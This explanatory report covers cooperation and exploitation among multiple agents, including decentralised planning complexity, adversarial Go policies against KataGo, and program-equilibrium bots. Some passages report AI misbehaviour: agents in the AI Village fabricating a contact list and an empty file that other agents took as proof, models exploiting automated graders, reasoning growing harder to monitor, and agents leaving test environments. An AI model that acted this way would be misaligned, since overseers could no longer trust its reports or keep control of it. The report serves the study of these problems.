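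Developers now apply the same idea to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains pairs of models on mathematics problems, with one model thinking and the other solving. If both receive the team's score, one can score well while contributing little. The training method instead estimates each model's contribution by comparing the team's result with its result without that model. Performance often improved, by an amount that depended on the model and the set of problems.

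That comparison can be more realistic for language models than it was for Wolpert and Tumer's agents. Their subtraction is only a calculation, and *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls it "fictional" because it ignores how the rest of the system would have reacted to the agent's absence. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that if the recorded text of a team's work contains everything that determines what happens next, a developer can change one contribution and run the rest again.

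### Checking the system before it runs

A designer who knows every agent's decision procedure can work out what the system will do. For the ten cars, this means checking eleven possible divisions of traffic. Chance events and partial information make the calculation longer, but it can still be done. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows how to do this for agents that each see only part of a situation. Once the agents' procedures are fixed, the designer can treat the group as a single agent that receives all the observations and follows a known rule, then compute its expected reward step by step. The computation may take exponential time, but it has a definite answer. If the group includes an outsider, the designer doesn't know that agent's procedure and has to guess it or allow for every procedure the outsider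 might use.

Where calculation is impractical, the designer can test all the agents together. Reid and colleagues recommend this even if every agent has passed its own tests, since agents that are safe on their own can fail in combination. They suggest starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a missing agent, a corrupted intermediate result or conflicting outputs from two tools, to see whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it.

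Full control also helps after deployment. An organisation that governs every agent can, without needing another company's agreement, log each agent's actions under its own identity, restore the agents to an earlier saved state, and make sure that stopping a supervising agent also stops the agents it launched.

Testing gives weaker assurance than calculation. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and that agents adapt to one another as they run. Testers therefore simplify the system, and the version they test can differ considerably from the one that is deployed.

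### One goal and separate views

Some problems remain hard even if one designer controls everything and all the agents have the same goal. Suppose two robots are pushing a box, and communicating takes time they could spend pushing. The designer has to decide in advance what each robot will do between messages, when it can rely only on its own sensors.

Bernstein and colleagues model such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The actions jointly determine a shared reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The designer chooses for each agent a policy that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive.

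The number of policies grows extremely fast. Suppose an agent receives one of two observations at each of five steps and chooses between two actions each time. There are 62 possible observation histories (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), so the agent has 2⁶² possible policies. Two such agents have 2¹²⁴ pairs of policies, or about 2 × 10³⁷.

Some methods are faster than trying every pair, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that none is fast in every case. For a single agent that sees the full state of its environment, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent has only a partial view, known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For two or more agents with separate partial views, deciding whether any set of policies reaches a given reward is NEXP-complete. This means the problem belongs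 to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The proof converts a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is whether a given set of tile types can cover a huge grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. Each agent sees the position of a random square and names a tile for it. The agents are penalised if their answers could not belong to the same correct tiling, for instance because the squares are adjacent and the tiles don't match. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same complete,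 correct tiling. Finding perfect policies therefore requires solving the puzzle, whose grid can be exponentially larger than its description.

The two agents in this proof have no conflict of interest and no reason to lie, and they struggle only because of what they cannot see. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a single agent can condense its whole history into an estimate of the current situation, while agents with separate views generally have no such summary. Each must also consider what the others may have seen and how they will act on it.

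Designers can avoid the worst of this by changing the task. If communication were free and instant, the agents could share all their information, and the designer could plan for them as if they were one agent. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem also becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but considerably easier, if the agents' observations together reveal the full state and no agent's actions affect another's state or observations. Giving the agents a goal state to reach does not by itself make the problem easier. These results concern finding the exact best policies in the worst case, and a designer may be content with good ones. In the contract net, for example, each node bids based on its local knowledge, and nobody computes the best overall assignment.

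### Copies that fail together

A designer who fills a system with copies of one agent gets the common behaviour that the cooperation theorem requires, but the copies also share the same flaws. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can make a whole population of agents fail at once, a risk they say has no equivalent in a workforce of employees who think independently.

Suppose five agents each answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistakes on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent, even though all five agree.

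Choosing different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Discussion can make this worse, because language models tend to move towards the apparent majority view. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that agents give their first answers without seeing anyone else's. A language model that grades other agents' work has the same problem, since it may overlook errors it would have made itself.

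A mixed group of agents can also fail together. This happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. Four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

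Designers have reasons to make agents alike in some ways and different in others. Two agents that must choose compatible moves do better with a shared rule, while an agent that checks another's work is more useful if it makes different mistakes. A designer can get some of both by giving the agents a common rule for dividing up work and using a different model to check the results.

### Owning a learned agent

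Calculating a closed system's behaviour requires knowing how its agents make decisions. This was known for Smith's sensor nodes, because programmers had written the rules each node used to rank announcements and bids. A language model's decision procedure instead comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well. The model's owner can run it on any input but cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cooperated with similar agents but not with identical ones, a rule few programmers would deliberately write.

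A company can therefore supply every agent in a system and still be unable to predict how they will behave. Reid and colleagues, writing for Australia's Gradient Institute in August 2026, list the main ways language-model agents fail when one organisation governs them all. This is the most closely governed of their three tiers.

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Communication failure | Agents misread, omit or wrongly fill in information when they hand over work |
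| Cascading failure | One agent accepts another's error as valid and builds on it |
| False consensus | Agents reinforce one another's shared mistake |
| Drift in shared understanding | Agents adapt to each other until their terms or records no longer match the facts or the task |
| Context leakage | An agent reveals one person's data while working for another |
| Attribution failure | Nobody can establish which agent caused an outcome, or who is answerable for that agent |
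| Confused deputy | An agent with permission to act carries out a request from an agent without it |
| Unauthorised sub-agents | Agents keep running after the supervising agent that launched them has stopped |
| Oversight failure | Agents act faster than people can review, or leave records too scattered to follow |
| Evaluation failure | Agents pass their tests singly but fail together, or an automated judge shares their errors |

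None of these failures requires an outsider or a conflict of interest. Communication failures are among the most common, and Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures. They give the example of a contractor who asks a company's assistant for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes the request on as plain text without saying where the contractor is travelling from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with required fields, the booking agent would have found the departure airport blank and asked for it.

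Forms can catch missing information, but they cannot guarantee that an agent interprets an instruction as its author intended. Reid and colleagues call this the specification-execution gap. It arises whenever an agent's reasoning during a task affects its actions in ways its designer could not fully settle beforehand.

More training does not reliably narrow the gap. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a description of the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent that has learned to cooperate in the situations its trainers anticipated may therefore fail to cooperate in others.

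A well-chosen reward, such as the difference utility, does not remove the difficulty either, because what an agent learns from the reward depends on training. Reid and colleagues warn that a model trained on an automated grader's scores may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. The agent then scores well in training without having acquired the objective its designer intended.

Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to learn why it acts as it does. Reid and colleagues still count this among the best tools available, although the reasoning does not always match the strategy a model follows. It may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's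 group is therefore putting more work into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey also cites unwanted actions against real people and systems as a reason for this work. In 2026, some developers' own agents left their test environments.

An organisation that cannot fully predict its own agents has reason to limit what they can do to one another. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating a task pass on only the permissions the task needs, and that the system recheck an agent's authority at every sensitive action. A request from another agent inside the organisation should not count as proof that anyone authorised it. These precautions would suit outside agents equally well, but the organisation can also stop, retrain or replace its own agents without asking anyone else.

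## How one outside agent exploits a cooperative population

A designer cannot stop or retrain an agent that belongs to somebody else. Brafman and Tennenholtz use the example of a warehouse to illustrate the trouble this can cause. The warehouse's designer builds robots to use and maintain it, and other designers' robots come to fetch equipment. To help all the robots work efficiently, the designer introduces social laws. Some regulate traffic, and one requires every robot to return each tool to its storage area after use.

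This works well until a new designer arrives, under pressure from his bosses to deliver better performance. He programs his robot to do whatever is best for its own results, regardless of the laws. The robot takes tools and doesn't bring them back, which saves it the return trip. Other robots then fail at their tasks because the tools are missing.

The new robot benefits from the law it breaks, since it finds tools in their places only because other robots put them there. Its designer can rely on this because the rule that makes the insiders cooperate also makes them predictable, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The warehouse's designer could hardly have kept the law secret, because other designers have to know it to build robots that obey it.

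The robot need not be clever, Brafman and Tennenholtz note, as long as its designer built it to maximise his own returns. They find the same weakness in consensus protocols, organisational structures and negotiated deals like those of Rosenschein and Genesereth, all of which rely on agents to do what the method prescribes. Inspecting the insiders individually would not reveal the problem, because each works as its designer intended.

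### What defectors cost the insiders

The prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report shows how the harm from one defector is spread across the insiders. Suppose 100 insiders always cooperate, one outsider always defects, and the agents meet in random pairs. The outsider gets 10 from every meeting. Each insider meets the outsider once in every hundred meetings, so its average payoff falls only from 2 to 1.88.

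Now let outsiders make up a share x of a large population. An agent's next partner is an outsider with probability x and an insider with probability 1 - x, which gives these average payoffs per meeting:

- insiders: 2(1 - x) - 10x = 2 - 12x
- outsiders: 10(1 - x) - 5x = 10 - 15x
- everyone: (1 - x)(2 - 12x) + x(10 - 15x) = 2 - 4x - 3x²

| Share of outsiders | Insiders' average | Outsiders' average | Everyone's average |
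|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 9.85 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 1.57 |
| 0.2 | -0.4 | 7 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | -4 | 2.5 | -0.75 |

When one agent in ten is an outsider, the insiders have lost 60% of their payoff, but the average payoff across the whole population has fallen by only about a fifth because it includes the outsiders' gains. When an insider meets an outsider, the insider gets 12 less than it would have got from another insider, while the outsider gets 8 more than it would have got by cooperating. The outsider's gain therefore offsets two thirds of the insider's loss in the average.

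The overall average can rise even as the insiders lose. Suppose defecting against a cooperator yields 20 instead of 10, and nothing else changes. If one agent in ten is an outsider, the insiders still average 0.8, but the outsiders now average 17.5. The population average is then 2.47, up from 2 before any outsider arrived, so a designer who watched only that average would conclude that opening the system had been a success.

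A designer should therefore track the insiders' payoffs separately. This does not require identifying outsiders, because the designer knows which agents are insiders. In the warehouse, the total number of jobs completed is a poor measure, because it includes the jobs that the new robot finishes faster by leaving its tools behind. A better measure is how often the designer's own robots find a storage place empty. Insiders' payoffs could also fall because of a fault in the insiders themselves. If the designer can tell which partner each insider met, comparing meetings between insiders with meetings involving outsiders will help to distinguish such a fault from exploitation.

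Assuming random pairing can also understate the harm to insiders. If outsiders made up one in ten agents and could deal only with insiders, they would get 10 every time, and the insiders' average would drop to about 0.67. The overall average would be 1.6, slightly higher than under random pairing, even though the insiders would be worse off.

A few defectors are also likely to attract more. If x is the outsiders' share of the population, an outsider's average exceeds an insider's by 8 - 3x. This is always positive, so the owner of a cooperating agent always has a reason to reprogram it to defect. Defectors do better than they would if everyone cooperated until their share passes 8/15 (about 53%), when insiders average -4.4. If agents can stay away and get 0, insiders do better to leave once the outsiders' share passes one in six. The outsiders then meet only one another and average -5 a meeting.

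### Four conditions for exploitation

The new designer's plan depends on four conditions: his robot has access to the insiders, the insiders cooperate predictably, the robot gains by not cooperating in return, and it faces no later consequence that outweighs the gain. Removing the conditions one at a time shows what the designer loses without each.

Without access, the robot never enters the warehouse and the insiders can go on trusting one another, but the system loses whatever honest visitors would have contributed. Barring strangers from the insiders' task doesn't remove access if they can still use the same environment, such as a road. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that took no part in their victims' task and could affect them only through the shared environment. The agents learned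 from signs that the victims were suffering damage or delay. In four scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, they cut the win rates of well-trained victims by between 87% and 96%. In simulated driving, the reduction was 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. These agents learned to cause harm whether or not they profited, so they were saboteurs more than exploiters, although Peng and colleagues imagine a company using the method to make a rival's cars crash.

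Predictable cooperation is harder to give up. If the insiders always defected, an outsider would get -5 instead of 10, but the insiders would also get -5 whenever they met one another. Cooperating at random doesn't help much either. To hold a defecting outsider to the 2 it could have earned in a fully cooperative population, the insiders would have to cooperate in no more than 7 meetings out of 15. At that rate they would average about -1 with one another, so denying the outsider the benefit of cooperation would mean losing all of it themselves. The insiders need to be predictable to one another but not to the outsider, so they must have some way to tell insiders from outsiders.

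Whether an outsider gains by deviating depends on the rule. If all the robots in the warehouse keep to the left, a robot that drives on the right mostly collides with oncoming traffic, so a selfish designer will program his robot to keep left without being asked. The rule about tools is different because obeying it takes time and the benefit goes to others. Changing the building might remove the gain from breaking this rule. If every robot had to pass the tool store on its way out, returning a tool would take almost no time. Selfish designers would then have little reason to break the rule, though a broken or hostile robot could still leave tools lying about.

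A consequence leaves the gain from defecting in place but adds a penalty afterwards. When nearly everyone else cooperates, defecting yields 8 more per meeting than cooperating, so a fine above 8 for each defection makes it unprofitable. If the designer detects only one defection in four, the fine has to exceed 32. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose programming some insiders to punish offenders. Any such remedy has to reach the offender, so a robot that visits only once may escape it.

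In a closed system, outsiders have no access by definition, but the other three conditions can all hold without anyone noticing. Suppose one designer builds insiders that always cooperate, and another builds insiders that can somehow recognise a defector and defect against it. While both systems stay closed, the agents in each average 2, and no one could tell from the logs which design is safer. If outsiders make up a tenth of each population, the first design averages 0.8 and the second 1.3.

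Years of trouble-free operation in a closed system are therefore evidence that the insiders work well together, but not that the system is robust to outsiders. Testing all the agents together before deployment doesn't measure this robustness either if every agent in the test is an insider.

### Go programs that trained against themselves

Researchers have used programs that play the board game Go to test whether an agent that succeeds in a closed population also succeeds against an outsider. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. The strongest programs learned mainly by self-play, in which one program plays both sides of many games and learns from the results. Its training population is closed because its only opponents are copies of itself.

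In Go, unlike in the warehouse, one player's win is the other's loss, so there is no cooperation between the copies for an opponent to exploit. There was some reason to expect self-play to produce robust players, because each copy is trying to beat the other. Certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a game like this.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a new program, the adversary, to beat a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its trainers could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but they could not read the numbers inside it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's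 replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next thousand games. So they trained a second adversary against the patched version.

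This adversary was trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious flaw. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

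More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not fix the flaw. Programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo was much stronger than the best human players, and the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

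The adversary is not a strong Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so no ranking fits the results. It won against KataGo by finding positions that KataGo handled badly and steering the game towards them.

A person can use the same method. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. The deciding game was a steady contest for territory, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

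Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. Contact with outsiders is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless some of them were looking for a weakness. An attacker also does not need access to the exact system it targets. Without further training, the second adversary won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but amateurs can beat this adversary and would normally have no chance against either program.

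### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

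Their second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the third defence, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might keep it from judging large rings correctly.

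| Defence | Against an attack that already existed | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from positions showing the attack | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% of games at 512 visits; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained on | Lost 81% at 512 visits to one adversary and 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
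| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits to the original adversary | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

The attacks also took less computation than the defences. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program had used less than 5% of that program's training computation. It won only 4% against deeper search, at 4,096 visits, so the defence did help. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that look only slightly different to human players. A different kind of attack induced KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, in a position where the rules then prevented it from taking a stone back.

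Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the weaknesses, but in their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They also propose letting the defender keep learning while an adversary is trying to exploit it. All of these adversaries trained against a frozen opponent, which kept making the same mistake no matter how many games it lost.

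After the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may have little reason to explore, so it may settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

Later work complicates that explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the mixed design cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so the weakness can appear without self-play. The common factor may be that hardly anyone in either set of games was trying to set up a ring. The improvement was measured on existing attacks,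 which earlier defences had also learned to resist.

How easily an outside agent can exploit a trained one also depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) tested self-play in several games by freezing each trained agent and training a new opponent to beat it. Agents trained with plain self-play were easier to exploit in games where training kept cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn. Comparing each new version with a running average of earlier ones helped in those games. In a game without such cycles, plain self-play was the hardest method to exploit, and the new opponent won only about a quarter of the time.

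Outsiders can manipulate language models through the text the models read. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that models trained against attackers that keep adapting were more robust on separate tests than models trained against fixed attackers.

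## Cooperating only with agents that can be recognised

Insiders can also protect themselves by cooperating only with agents they recognise as insiders. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if insiders never misidentify anyone, they still get 2 from one another, while a defecting outsider gets -5 from each insider it meets instead of 10. If outsiders make up a share x of the population, the insiders average 2 - 7x, compared with 2 - 12x if they cooperate with everyone. Their remaining loss comes from meetings with outsiders, which now end in mutual defection.

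### What a forger can expect

Suppose a defecting outsider passes as an insider with probability e. It gets 10 when it passes and -5 when it doesn't, so it expects

10e - 5(1 - e) = 15e - 5.

Its owner could instead have it comply honestly, behaving as an insider would and getting 2 per meeting. Forging beats honest compliance only if 15e - 5 is greater than 2, so e must exceed 7/15, or about 47%. A test that catches 54% of forgeries is therefore enough to make forging worse than complying.

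This holds only if an honest outsider can pass the test. If the insiders reject every outsider however it behaves, an outsider that defects openly gets -5, and forging is better at any e above zero. If outsiders can also stay away and get 0, forging is better only when e is above one third. A test that any cooperative agent can pass therefore deters forgery better than an equally accurate test that only the designer's own agents can pass.

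Insiders may also fail to recognise each other. If each insider wrongly rejects another with probability f, independently of what the other does, their average payoff when they meet is 2 - 4f - 3f², or 1.57 at f = 10%. If honest outsiders face the same 10% risk of rejection, forging is worthwhile once e exceeds about 44%. Making a test stricter usually lowers e but raises f.

An outsider that finds a working disguise can reuse it, as the Go-playing adversaries did with the ring attack. The designer should therefore estimate e for the best disguise an attacker is likely to find, which may be much higher than the rate at which ordinary strangers are accepted by accident.

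### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

The simplest test compares programs character by character. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which two owners each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's text before it moves. The central example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace it back to work from the 1980s.

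If both owners submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each owner gets 2. If one owner submits anything else, the other owner's CliqueBot defects, and the owner who switched gets -5 at best. The two programs therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the game between the owners. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It requires no repeated play and, unlike superrationality, does not assume that good reasoners will think alike.

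An outsider cannot exploit CliqueBot by copying it, because a true copy cooperates. The outsider would have to show one program and run another.

CliqueBot needs to see the whole of the other program, and it defects if it finds any difference from its own, even an extra space or a renamed variable. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Likewise, an insider with last week's software update would reject another insider without it.

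Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the difficulty with two charitable funds, each run by an AI system and each with $10,000 to give away. Each values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units, but if both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000. They could escape this prisoner's dilemma by submitting the same program, but in practice each fund's software probably contains code specific to its own causes, so the programs would not match.

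A designer could give the insiders a list of approved programs instead. That works for a few known versions, but somebody has to choose the programs in advance, and the insiders will reject a cooperative newcomer that isn't on the list.

Letting programs read each other's code doesn't alone determine which outcome their owners reach, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimise its payoff, including very unequal outcomes. Separate owners therefore have to settle on compatible programs, while a designer who supplies both agents can choose the programs directly.

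### Programs that look for a proof

A more flexible program examines what its opponent will do, however the opponent is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes one such program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so e is zero when the code it reads is genuine.

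The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots meet. Each needs a proof about the other's move, which depends on a proof about its own, so the proof searches seem circular. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports that, in audiences totalling about 100 computer science students and faculty members, about 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

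In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument applies this to the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

1. Suppose the statement had a proof. Each FairBot would find the proof, and since it shows that the other cooperates, each would cooperate.
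2. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, and the formal system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

A real program has to stop searching eventually. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* shows that the argument still works when each program checks only proofs of up to k characters, provided k is large enough. This version of the program is called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

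Its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default, because the same circular argument now proves defection. CUPOD is also exploitable. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled an open problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by proving that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. In the earlier table, that gives DUPOC 10 and CUPOD -10. Insiders that cooperate with strangers by default can therefore lose to a program that its owner designed only for self-protection.

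Proof-based programs need to see the opponent's complete source code, but they accept much more variation in that code than CliqueBot does. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different proof systems. They fail to cooperate with a cooperative opponent whose code is too complex to analyse, because they find no proof within the search limit. This gives outside designers a reason to make their agents easy to check.

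The search is also slow, because a program that tries every possible string takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Two programs can avoid nearly all of this work by trying a known proof first, but only if somebody has already found a proof for that opponent.

An outsider can also use proofs to exploit insiders. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this as a fault and corrects it with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. An outsider running PrudentBot would therefore cooperate with insiders that check their partners and defect against those that trust everyone, leaving them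 with -10.

Simulating an opponent takes less computation than proving what it will do. A program could run its opponent and copy the result, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that avoids this by cooperating outright 1% of the time and simulating its opponent the other 99%. When two copies meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and each run above it copies that result. The chain contains 100 runs on average. A program that always defects gains little, since its opponent cooperates only 1% of the time, and it averages -4.85.

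The method gets harder with more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program with two opponents has to run two simulations, each of which may start two more, so the number of simulations can grow very quickly.

### One number instead of the whole program

Agents often cannot see each other's source code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that two agents can sometimes cooperate knowing only a single number that measures how differently they make the decision at hand.

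In the simplest example, each owner chooses a threshold for their agent. Each agent observes a difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. It cooperates if this difference is no larger than its own threshold. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

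If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose the first owner lowers the threshold to 0.9 so that its agent defects more often. The gap is now 0.1, so the second agent defects 10% of the time. The first agent faces the same gap with a lower threshold, so it defects 20% of the time. It gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever its partner does, for an average gain of 0.2 and an average loss of 0.3. The change leaves the first owner worse off, and no other change would benefit the owner either.

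The result depends on the payoffs. In the earlier table, an agent gains 8 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 12 when its partner stops cooperating. The same change of threshold would gain it about 1.6 and lose it about 1.2, so the agent would benefit from the change and cooperation would break down. To prevent that, the partner's cooperation has to fall more steeply as the two policies become more different. A measure of difference that jumped as soon as the policies differed would be steep enough, but it would bring back CliqueBot's fragility.

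Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks on a more complicated version of the game. In 26 runs, pairs of networks took turns learning the best reply to each other from a random start, and no pair learned to cooperate. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. After that preparation, 26 of the 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was -2.77, where full cooperation gives -1 and full defection gives -5.

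Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a network which has learned to tell copies from random opponents may not be able to tell a cooperative opponent from one that is still uncooperative after training. An exploitative outsider in an open system would probably be a trained, uncooperative opponent. The measure also has to concern the decision itself, unlike the coin-toss scores that misled some of the language models tested by Kundu and colleagues.

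Duclaux and colleagues measured how much programs must know about each other before cooperation can take hold. They gave each of eight simple programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, only a probability estimate of which program it was facing. Each cooperated only if it was sufficiently confident that it faced a suitable partner, and programs that earned more than average then became more common. When the required confidence was 80%, every population ended in mutual defection if the estimate removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and every population reached full cooperation if it removed 48%. When programs required certainty, they cooperated fully only if the estimate identified the opponent exactly. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs, but the results suggest that a small loss of information can end cooperation abruptly.

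### Recognition by opening moves

Agents that cannot see each other's code can still recognise each other by their behaviour. A team from the University of Southampton used this in 2004, in a tournament marking 20 years since Robert Axelrod's contests between programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played a long game against every other, and the highest total score won. Teams could enter more than one program. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a news article on the result, reports 223 entries, 60 of them from Southampton.

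*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains the method. Each team program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a code word and compared its opponent's opening with the team's code words. In the design the paper describes, one program is the leader and the others are ordinary members. After the opening, and ignoring accidental moves, the games go as follows.

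| Pairing | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Ordinary member and leader | 0 for the member, 5 for the leader |
| Two ordinary members | 3 each |
| Ordinary member and a rival that retaliates | 1 each |
| Leader and a rival that reciprocates cooperation | 3 each |

Members let the leader defect against them for the rest of the game. They defect against every rival, which holds each rival to 1 point per round instead of the 3 it could earn through mutual cooperation. In the 2004 tournament, more than a quarter of a rival's games were against Southampton programs. One of those programs won the noisy tournament, and the Southampton team won again in 2005.

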